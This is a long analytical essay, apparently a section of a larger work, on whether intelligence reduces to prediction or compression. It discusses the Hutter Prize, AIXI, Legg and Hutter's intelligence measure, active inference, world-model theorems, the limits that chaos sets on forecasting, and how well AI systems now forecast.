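Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB, so counting them makes a compressed gigabyte 140 times the size of the original. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would have to compress nearly 600 GB of text to beat gzip. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the writer Gwern concludes that GPT-5 comes out "stupider than a cat" under the prize's rules, and makes a similar calculation for larger models. Suppose one model is 1 TB larger than another and saves an extra 0.01 bits, or 0.00125 bytes, per byte of text. The larger model would have to compress 1 TB / 0.00125, or about 800 TB of text, to make up for its extra size.

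The rules also limit computing power to about one processor core and 10 GB of memory. Gwern argues that this is why, after 20 years, the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI. A transformer by the programmer Fabrice Bellard reached first place on Mahoney's own benchmark, which uses the same file with looser limits.

One reply is that a model's size becomes negligible if it compresses enough text. Another is to count the size of the training program instead of the parameters. Delétang and colleagues note that this penalizes large networks less but takes a great deal of computation.

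Gwern would stop counting a program's size against its score and instead prevent cheating by testing programs on text that does not exist yet. Entrants would submit a frozen model, and the organisers would later score how well it predicted the changes people made to Wikipedia in the following month or year. All entrants would have the same limit on computation. Each would also see the current champion's predictions, so only new information would earn points. Gwern argues that this would test some knowledge of the world, since predicting an edit can require guessing which facts will go out of date.

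All of these replies succeed in defending large models. The last one does so by giving up the shortest total description, the quantity that connected the contest to Kolmogorov complexity. That leaves only the log loss on unseen text, so the reply is a defence of prediction rather than compression.

### Detail that people throw away

Someone who has understood a novel can usually retell the story but not recite the text, whereas a lossless compressor has to preserve every comma. Mahoney accepted that people are much better at keeping what matters than at keeping everything, but he preferred lossless compression because a contest in lossy compression would need human judges. He also thought that the difference between the two was small. If there are 1,000 ways of expressing the idea in a sentence, specifying which one was used takes only log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This estimate may be too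 low for a long sentence, since ten places where either of two synonyms would do already give 1,024 versions, and changes in word order add many more.

The better reply is that the detail does not have to be in the model. Queloz and Beckmann use a standard way of dividing up the total length:

total length = L(M) + L(D | M).

L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of the data once the model is known. In a compressed record of the planets, the model would contain the laws of motion, and the second part would contain the starting positions and measurement errors. The model leaves out detail, as a person's understanding does, and the second part supplies what is needed to recover the original.

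Qin and Zhang instead relax the requirement to recover the original. In their experiment with short children's stories, the receiver only had to produce a story that another language model judged equivalent to the original. Exact encoding took 445.5 bits per story. With the looser standard, the average was 292.1 bits when the system tried one summary and 127.5 bits when it could choose among 64. Stricter standards of equivalence made the codes longer.

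This comes closer to what a reader does, but the experimenters, not the system, decided that the conflict, the events and the ending mattered. Lossy compression needs a purpose before it can start, because a proofreader and a film director need different things from the same story. Knowing what to ignore for a given purpose seems to be a large part of intelligence.

### Compression that explains nothing

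Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws, which improved people's understanding of the heavens. Queloz and Beckmann point out that a stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue, by abbreviating recurring words, without learning anything about the planets. The program gzip also makes files smaller without understanding their contents.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is a "shadow" of understanding. Understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes the subject more predictable, and whatever is predictable does not need to be stored separately. Compression follows from understanding, but a compressed file does not show what its author understood. The stenographer also found a real pattern, but it was in Brahe's notation, so it would help with other catalogues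 written in the same way but not with predicting where Venus will be next month.

A defender can reply that the stenographer's compression is worse. Suppose shorthand cuts each catalogue entry from 100 bits to 50, while Kepler's laws take 5,000 bits to write down but leave only 10 bits per entry for what they fail to predict. Shorthand gives the shorter description if the catalogue has fewer than 125 entries. With 10,000 entries, shorthand needs 500,000 bits and the laws need 105,000. Given enough data, the search for the shortest description leads to the laws.

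The total length also accounts for cases where a shorter set of principles is harder to use. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the rest from a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements become almost unreadable. The vocabulary is smaller, but everyday reasoning takes more symbols, so the total for that purpose is larger. For someone studying logic itself, the discovery that one symbol is enough is an insight.

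This reply works well for the best possible compression of plentiful data. But real systems reach only the compression their training finds, and two systems with the same score may have found different patterns. So a language model's compression score isn't enough to tell whether the model has captured the world that a text describes or only regularities in the wording. Asking the model about new and hypothetical cases is more informative, because shallow patterns tend to fail there.

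### Learning something new

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it needed. By this definition, a model that compresses text very well after reading most of the internet may be highly skilled but only moderately intelligent. Its final compression rate doesn't measure how much practice it needed to reach that level.

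Defenders of the compression view can answer Chollet well if they count the bits used throughout learning. For example, two programs could start with no knowledge of a language and compress the same long text as they read it, both using 8 bits per character at first and eventually 1. If the first program drops to 1 bit after 1,000 characters and the second after a million, the first uses 7,000 extra bits while learning and the second uses 7 million. The faster learner produces the shorter file, so the total length reflects the efficiency that Chollet has in mind.

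ARC puzzles provide a practical test. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built CompressARC, a small neural network with 76,000 parameters that learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It starts each puzzle with random weights and searches for a short description of the given grids. The description consists of information fed into the network and corrections to the network's output wherever it is wrong. About 20 minutes of training shortens their combined length, and the network then fills in the missing grid. Liao and Gu hope that the shortest description of the given grids will contain the rule.

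In one puzzle, lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre: red above, blue below, green to the right and yellow to the left. Liao and Gu examined the information the network had kept after a successful run. It included the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, while most of the other places where the network could have stored information were empty. Compression had extracted the rule in that run, but in some repeat runs the network lost a necessary piece of information and usually failed.

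With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation set. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of compression, because Liao and Gu also designed their network specially for ARC. They built it so that rotating a grid or swapping its colours would not matter, added operations such as shifting by one pixel, and used the benchmark's training puzzles to improve the design. The length that CompressARC minimises includes neither this design nor the network's weights, so it leaves out some of what Chollet would count as a head start.

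Systems trained on far more data score much higher. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in 2024 on a different, partly private set of puzzles, so language models had nearly solved this first version of ARC before CompressARC appeared. CompressARC's 20% is still impressive by Chollet's standard, because it was trained on only a handful of grids.

In these puzzles, though, the examples are already chosen. A scientist or a child learning to cook also has to decide what to try next, and a good choice can save months of practice. Total code length measures how quickly a system learns from the data it receives, but it doesn't measure how well the system finds better data.

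## Whether choosing what to do is a kind of prediction

A scientist can predict what each possible experiment might show, but must still choose which one to run. On the broad reading of the prediction view, that choice is also part of prediction. We can test this claim against the mathematical theory of ideal agents, which specifies everything an agent needs to make a choice.

### What AIXI adds to prediction

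Hutter's AIXI joins Solomonoff's ideal predictor to a rule for choosing actions. At each step it takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. In *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), the rule for the action at step k is:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−length(q))

The symbols in braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

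- The last sum is the prediction. It adds up the weights of all programs q that would respond to the actions a₁…aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this sum as Solomonoff's prior with actions added.
- The bracket is the total reward from now until the last step, m.
- Each of the other sums averages over what might follow an action, and each max picks the action with the best average. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next, just as a chess player sees the opponent's reply before moving again.

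Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit everything it has observed, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the shorter program is correct, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. If the longer one is correct, the rewards are swapped. The left lever's average reward is therefore 0.8 and the right lever's is 0.2, so AIXI pulls the left one. If we replace "max" with "min" in the formula, the new agent makes exactly the same predictions but pulls the right lever.

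AIXI predicts its rewards along with its observations, so predictions supply every number in its formula, but they don't supply the instruction to make the total reward as large as possible. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, names learning and planning as the agent's two key elements and treats decision as a step after prediction. The formula also doesn't determine what the rewards are for. Approximations of AIXI have learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules, and they would have learned to lose if losing had been rewarded.

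### Scoring an agent by its rewards

The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence also depends on reward. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter review definitions by psychologists and find a common idea in them, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

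V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and simpler environments get more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

AIXI has the highest possible score. Hutter had already ranked agents in a similar way in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, where one agent is at least as intelligent as another if it can expect at least as much reward whatever the circumstances. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still treats AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

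Accurate prediction usually helps an agent score well on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but the measure doesn't reward it directly. They describe a very complex environment that gives an agent the maximum reward whatever it does, even though the agent is unlikely to predict what it will observe next.

Another example is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward at each step. Climbing brings nothing, but sliding down on the next step brings a much larger reward. One agent records which rewards followed which actions and nearly always takes the action with the best immediate reward, so it mostly stays at the bottom. A second agent keeps the same kind of records but chooses by the total of the next two rewards, so it climbs. The first agent sometimes climbs by chance, so its records can also include the reward for sliding down, but it scores lower because it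 doesn't use that knowledge to plan.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine, as Kolmogorov complexity does, and that simple environments dominate it. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score comes almost entirely from the few with a complexity of 100 bits or less. The chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

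Legg and Hutter also had to justify including goals. They accept that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequences. This seems too strong, because people can check a weather model's forecasts and plan their week around them, although the model has no objective of its own. Legg and Hutter could treat each forecast as an action that earns a reward if it is right, which would make prediction one task among many. That is a reasonable way to measure agents, but it doesn't refute someone who uses "intelligence" to mean only predictive accuracy.

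### Two agents with the same forecasts

Agents with the same forecasts can choose differently even when they want nearly the same thing, unlike the engineer and the saboteur at the dam, who wanted opposite things. Suppose a factory has two production plans. Plan 1 makes 1,000 paperclips and has a 0.8 chance of polluting a river. Plan 2 makes 600 paperclips and has a 0.1 chance of polluting it. Two agents agree on these figures, but one scores a plan only by its paperclips, while the other also subtracts 1,000 if the river is polluted.

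| What the agent counts | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 1,000 | 600 | Plan 1 |
| Paperclips, minus 1,000 for pollution | 1,000 − 0.8 × 1,000 = 200 | 600 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 500 | Plan 2 |

Both agents will have the same log loss whatever happens to the river, so no test of their forecasts could tell them apart. They differ in the penalty they subtract for pollution. An agent that subtracts less than about 571 will choose plan 1, and one that subtracts more will choose plan 2.

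Better forecasts can still change what an agent does. If new evidence lowered plan 1's risk to 0.3, the second agent would value that plan at 700 and switch to it. No evidence about the river would change the first agent's choice, because it doesn't care about the river.

### Prediction and steering

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by two kinds of work, prediction and steering. Anything that does this work counts as an intelligence, whatever it has inside, just as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion counts as an engine. The stock market predicts a company's future earnings by putting a price on them, and the chess program Stockfish steers a game to checkmate.

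Steering involves both skill and a destination. Much of the skill is the same for everyone, which is why a driving instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will go. But judging how well someone has steered requires knowing the destination. If Alice and Bob each end up with a pineapple pizza, Alice has steered badly because she hates pineapple, while Bob has steered well because he likes it.

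The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, on which the supplement rests this division, concerns an agent that chooses between gambles with known probabilities. Its preferences must meet four conditions:

- Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
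- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A with some third gamble to the same mixture of B with that gamble.

There is then a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The conditions do not depend on what the outcomes are, so they allow a utility function that counts only paperclips, just as they allow one that also counts clean rivers.

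The supplement concludes more from this theorem than it supports. The theorem starts from known probabilities, so it cannot show that an agent has its own beliefs. A later theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage derives both beliefs and utilities from an agent's choices, under stronger conditions. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it may be possible to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Such theorems show how an agent's choices can be described, not what the agent has learned or how it works inside. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. They don't expect real AIs to have separate modules for prediction and steering, and they note that good prediction requires some steering, such as designing experiments.

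They conclude, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." The first half has good mathematical support. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates a classic result about predictors that weigh many hypotheses and update the weights as evidence arrives. If the true hypothesis starts with some weight, the predictor's probabilities for the whole future almost certainly converge to the true ones. Two such predictors that see the same data therefore come to agree, however different their initial weights were.

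The condition is hard to meet when two predictors try to predict each other. Each one's hypotheses have to include the other, whose behaviour depends on its own hypotheses about the first. Ordinary AIXI doesn't meet the condition, because its hypotheses don't include any environment that contains another AIXI.

The paperclip example supports the second half of the slogan, about destinations, as far as prediction goes, since the two agents could share every piece of evidence and still disagree about the plans. The example leaves open whether some other part of intelligence would bring their destinations together.

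### The case that choosing is predicting

Agüera y Arcas has a good reason to resist the division. In *What Is Intelligence?*, he takes a functional view of minds, which defines a thing by what it does. An implant that does everything a kidney does is a kidney, whatever its material. Likewise, two functions are equivalent if they always give the same outputs for the same inputs.

The same reasoning applies to choice. An agent's way of choosing assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. A perfect prediction of the agent's next action assigns the same probabilities. On the functional view, a machine that predicts what a skilled agent would do, and then does it, is a skilled agent and really chooses, just as an implant that does a kidney's work is really a kidney.

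The link Agüera y Arcas sees between intelligence and life also explains where preferences come from. In the Poggio Lab interview, he counted even bacteria and mushrooms as intelligent, because they model their surroundings and respond in ways that keep them alive. Nobody has to give a bacterium the goal of surviving, because bacteria that didn't act to survive would have died out.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed this idea into a theory of the brain called active inference. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, explain that an organism can reduce its prediction errors in two ways. It can change its model to fit what it senses, which is perception, or change the world to fit its model, which is action. Someone who reaches for a cup, for instance, first predicts the feeling of holding it, and the arm then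 moves until the prediction comes true.

The quantity that the organism reduces is called free energy. It is the sum of two parts:

free energy = −log P(o) + D.

The first part is the log loss on the observation o, known in the theory as surprise. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the organism's beliefs about what caused the observation and the best beliefs it could have, given its model. Perception reduces D by improving the beliefs. Action reduces surprise by bringing about observations that are likely under the model. The theory therefore seems to explain both perception and action with one principle, which is the same log loss that pretraining reduces in a language model.

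### The dark room

Animals go out to look for food, mates and sometimes novelty. If organisms only wanted to avoid surprise, an animal should instead find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen to it, at least until it starved.

Friston answers that surprise depends on the model, and that an animal's model comes from its evolution as well as its own experience. Under a mouse's model, a full stomach and a steady body temperature are likely. Staying in the room would soon bring hunger and cold, which are very unlikely under that model, so the mouse leaves. This solves the problem, but only because the mouse expects the conditions it needs.

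Such an expectation behaves differently from a forecast. Suppose a hiker lost in the snow has a body temperature of 35°C and falling. An ordinary forecaster would follow the trend and predict 34°C. If the hiker's expectation of 37°C were also revised to fit the evidence, it would no longer give the hiker any reason to look for shelter. Active inference handles this with precision, a measure of how much weight each signal gets. When an expectation is precise enough, the organism keeps it despite the evidence and changes the world to match it, so the expectation is a goal.

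A short calculation shows that almost any goal can take this form. Take a utility function U and define "expected" probabilities P* by

P*(o) = 2^(U(o)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise of an outcome is then −log₂ P*(o) = log₂ Z − U(o). Since Z is the same for every outcome, the plan with the lowest average surprise is always the plan with the highest expected utility.

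Suppose one unit of utility is worth 100 paperclips to the agent that cares about the river. Then 1,000 clips are worth 10 units with a clean river and 0 with a polluted one, and 600 clips are worth 6 with a clean river and −4 with a polluted one. The average surprise is about 8.1 bits for plan 1 and 5.1 bits for plan 2, so the agent chooses plan 2, as before. The agent that counts only clips has a different P*, which gives plan 1 the lower surprise.

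These "expectations" would be very inaccurate forecasts. For the agent that cares about the river, P* assigns a 94% probability to getting 1,000 clips and a clean river, although neither plan has more than a 20% chance of producing that outcome. The agent still needs the true figures of 0.8 and 0.1 to work out how surprising each plan is likely to be. It therefore has two sets of probabilities, one that it corrects using evidence and another that represents what it wants.

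Full versions of active inference also favour actions that bring useful information, which helps explain curiosity, but they keep both sets. So the theory still has goals, which it writes into the predictions. Poth and colleagues note that the theory begins by assuming that organisms have objective goals, such as staying alive and reproducing. They defend accurate prediction as an account of biological intelligence, but add that adaptive behaviour also depends on having a body that ties predictions to real constraints.

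### Predicting what a successful agent would do

Some machines act by predicting what a successful agent would do. The Decision Transformer, a design from 2021, learns from recorded games in which each move comes with the score the player went on to earn. To play well, it is given a high target score and predicts the moves that would go with it. It doesn't search for the best move, so this looks like choice by prediction alone.

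The machine's goal is set by the score it starts from. With a low score, the same network would predict a poor player's moves. Likewise, a model trained on factory records could predict what follows "1,000 paperclips" or "a clean river", and would act differently in each case.

Choosing an action by predicting what successful people did can also lead to bad choices when luck is involved. Suppose that 100,000 people buy lottery tickets and 50 of them become rich, while 1,000 people start businesses and 10 of them become rich. Starting a business gives a 1% chance of wealth, which is 20 times the chance from buying a ticket. But 50 of the 60 rich people bought tickets. Given that someone became rich, a perfect predictor will therefore assign an 83% probability to their having bought a ticket, and a machine that acts on that prediction will usually buy one.

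A good choice depends on the probability of success given the action, so it is a mistake to use the probability of the action given success. One remedy is to work out the probability of success for every action and take the action with the highest, but this brings back the maximisation that prediction was supposed to replace. Another is to learn from experts who already choose well. The machine can then act well without maximising anything, but the experts did the choosing, and someone decided which experts to copy.

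Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter and Agüera y Arcas, take self-prediction much further. They describe Self-AIXI, an earlier variant of AIXI that predicts its own later behaviour instead of planning its whole future. For each action it could take now, it estimates the reward it would get if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A chess player does something similar by choosing a promising position and trusting that good moves will follow. Each improved choice becomes part of Self-AIXI's record, so it learns to expect further improvements. Under certain assumptions, its behaviour converges to AIXI's.

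Prediction thus does nearly all of the planning, but an agent still needs a reward and a way to select the action with the highest expected reward. The same is true of the new agents in the paper, which use a single model to predict both the world and themselves. When they act, they ignore their prediction of their own action and look for the policy with the highest expected reward.

These agents also show that the same forecasts and goals may not determine a choice. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. It defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues use the evidential rule, under which the agent also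 considers what its action is evidence of. If it cooperates, its copy almost certainly will too, so it expects about 3 points from cooperating and about 1 from defecting. Both rules can start from the same facts and payoffs, so an agent also needs a rule for turning predictions into a choice, and people still disagree about which rule is right.

A weaker form of the functional argument still holds. A machine that perfectly predicts a skilled agent's actions and carries them out does choose as that agent would. But it then has the agent's goals as well as the agent's skill, because both shape the actions it predicts. Perfect copies of the clip counter and the agent that cares about the river would still choose different plans.

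### Why capable agents have to predict

The link from choosing to prediction is stronger than the link from prediction to choosing. In the 1990s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could react to its surroundings without representing them. Richens and colleagues proved that this cannot work for agents with a wide enough range of abilities. An observer can work out a predictive model of such an agent's environment from the choices it makes when given different goals.

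Suppose a robot opens a certain door on 30% of its attempts. Someone gives it the goal of either pressing a red button and then opening the door on at most k of 100 attempts, or pressing a blue button and then opening it on more than k. If k is 10, a competent robot presses blue, and if k is 50, it presses red. Its choice changes when k is around 30, which reveals the probability that the door will open. By repeating this for every situation and action, an observer can build a complete model of how the environment changes without looking inside the robot.

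The theorem also limits the error. Let P be the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be the estimate from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one. With that δ and a true probability of 0.3, the estimate is within 7 percentage points for n = 101 and within 0.7 points for n = 10,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

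The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent must see the whole state and must not act at random. Its failure rate must also stay within the limit on goals like those in the door example, although the proof needs only a small set of them. The result doesn't cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach on the next step even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Even a capable agent may be badly wrong about rare events.

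An experiment suggests that the method can work even when the theorem's assumptions fail. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks those assumptions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings or sometimes act at random. To do more than half as well as the best possible agent, an agent that sometimes acts at random must still learn how its environment works, though its choices yield a less accurate model.

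The theorem by Richens and colleagues is the best evidence that general intelligence requires prediction, but it does not show that choosing is a kind of prediction. They compare three problems: planning, which finds good actions given a model and a goal; inferring a goal from actions and a model; and recovering a model from actions and goals, which their theorem does. In all three, the goal is separate from the model. They also point out that an accurate model can guide an agent toward any well-defined objective. Moreover, the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

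An agent's goals can affect what it needs to predict. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that a world model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. A courier needs to know which roads are icy, while an ornithologist needs to know which birds are in the trees along those roads.

### Whether superintelligence needs either

In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that prediction and reward would still define minds far beyond the human level. Such minds might not experience time as a line, which could make prediction less important to them, and seeking reward might be a habit of early minds that live with scarcity. Goertzel accepts that both are closely related to intelligence in people and animals, and had earlier proposed a definition of intelligence similar to Legg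 and Hutter's.

Goertzel presents these ideas as speculation, and the point about time is weaker than it looks, because a mind can also predict what it will learn about the past, as when a historian predicts the contents of an unopened letter. Only a mind that had already observed everything would have nothing left to predict. The point about reward is a stronger objection to AIXI, which receives its reward as a signal, than to the broader idea of steering, because a mind without scarcity could still prefer some outcomes to others.

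Goertzel also quotes a comment by Matt Mahoney that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power. Mahoney did not think the intelligence of any of them was related to prediction. Humanity is a poor example, because scientists forecast eclipses and markets price future harvests better than any one person could alone. Evolution is a better one, since it produced eyes and wings without forecasting anything. A possible reply from Legg and Hutter is that trying a vast number of solutions may eventually succeed without much intelligence. They think intelligence lies in learning and adapting as quickly as the problem allows, whereas evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a wing.

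## What a system that only predicts could and could not do

On the strict reading of the prediction view, a system that gave better probabilities than any person on every question would be a superintelligence, even if it did nothing else. Its users would still have to decide what to ask and what to do about the answers.

### The limit set by chaos

Even this system could not predict everything. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the state of every object, so that the future held no uncertainty for it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that no measurement is perfect, and that in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size ε and grows tenfold a day, it reaches ε × 10^t after t days. A forecast that becomes useless when the error reaches size E therefore lasts

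t = log₁₀(E / ε) days.

Measuring a million times more precisely divides ε by 10⁶, which buys only six more days.

Physics also limits how small ε can get. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, so greater intelligence could not extend the forecast much further.

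Weather may be even harder to predict. In the atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest, so each gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added a day and each later one added half as much as the last, no amount of precision would add more than two days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, and have long thought that it limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks.

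AI weather models now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, but they lack the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors quickly grow. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace both facts to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They compared versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather with different time steps. With one-hour steps, errors grew much more like they do in physics-based models, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, versus 9.3 days for 24-hour steps. A predictor can therefore improve by leaving out things that really happen, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the model represents the world faithfully.

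Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of another AI model, GraphCast, until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed. The forecasts were then useful for 27.5 days by a standard measure. But this method requires the weather that a forecaster is trying to predict, and nobody knows how to find such starting conditions without it. Some of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for GraphCast's own faults, since the adjustments cut GraphCast's errors by 86% at ten days but cut Pangu-Weather's by 21% at most.

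Chaos still leaves room for a system to be far more capable than people. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no intelligence can plan many bounces ahead in pinball, but computers have far surpassed people at chess. Averages are often predictable even in a chaotic system. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

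An agent can also get around chaos by acting. A good pinball player aims for the parts of the table where the ball is easier to control, and a pilot corrects for each gust of wind instead of forecasting them all. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that the more someone can control outcomes, the less they need long-range forecasts. This is a good reply on behalf of superintelligent agents, but it doesn't help a pure predictor, which has to leave any corrections to its users.

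### Whether a predictor could improve itself

Bostrom has argued that a machine might become superintelligent quickly by improving itself. In his model, intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If a smarter system puts in proportionally more effort and the resistance stays the same, growth is exponential. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that resistance might rise with intelligence too, because the easiest improvements come first. With positive constants a, b, c and d, the rate would then be

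dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d),

which levels off at a/c. Intelligence would keep growing, but at a steady pace.

Benthall argues that prediction in particular resists self-improvement. An ideal predictor updates its belief in a hypothesis H after seeing data D by Bayes' rule, P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D). There are four ways to do this better:

- It can calculate the rule more accurately, but no better than perfectly.
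- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better prior probabilities P(H), but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence.
- It can get better data, which has no known limit but has to come from the outside world.

Benthall concludes that a predictor cannot improve very far by computation alone, and that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

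A reader commenting on the LessWrong post of *Don't Fear the Reaper* objected that this model leaves out key parts of reasoning. The paper concedes that its argument is not decisive. The larger problem is that a limit may be very far away. No real system comes close to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, so predictions could still become much more accurate. Some systems have also improved greatly through computation alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, with no data beyond the rules.

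But chess is a special case because its rules determine everything that can happen. Thinking alone can't reveal how many trout live in a lake that nobody has surveyed. Benthall's argument is therefore strongest for questions about particular facts that have left few traces in the available data.

### How well AI forecasts now

Forecasting tournaments test prediction on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In the spring 2026 round of a series run by the website Metaculus, for example, entrants had to predict how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in late August 2026, before the summer Cup ended. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models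 could not compete with the best people. In November 2026, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concluded that AI now equals or beats the best human performance on traditional forecasting questions, including those in the Cup.

A direct comparison over the same summer ended in a statistical tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

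Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes that AI has caught up. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that relies on market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts to news. That could be a weakness on some questions, but the Metaculus results make it hard to argue that the best people are still far ahead overall.

Conditional questions are a harder test. Alexander lists them among the open problems and gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Making decisions with a predictor requires answers to such questions, but they are hard to score because only one of the possible actions ever happens.

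### Why good prediction takes planning

The AI systems that do best in these tournaments do more than predict. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes them as language models inside larger programs that research each question at length, using tools and passing parts of the work to other models. Metaculus has found that systems that search repeatedly, using what they have learned so far to guide each new search, tend to do better than systems that run all their searches at once.

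Research of this kind requires choices and sometimes planning, even when the only aim is an accurate forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a new bridge a 50% chance of opening on time, for an expected log loss of 1 bit. An engineer's report would move that probability to either 90% or 10%, reducing the expected loss to 0.47 bits. A search of local newspapers would move it only to 60% or 40%, for an expected loss of 0.97 bits. If there is time for just one, the forecaster should read the report. With more time, it might be better to plan ahead and start with a source that contains little information about the bridge but shows where to look next.

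Some questions can't be answered well without an experiment. If a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sickest patients, its records will show that people who take the drug die more often. A system can use those records to predict accurately which patients will die and still be unable to predict what would happen if every patient took the drug. A trial that gave the drug to patients at random would answer that question, but someone has to decide to run it.

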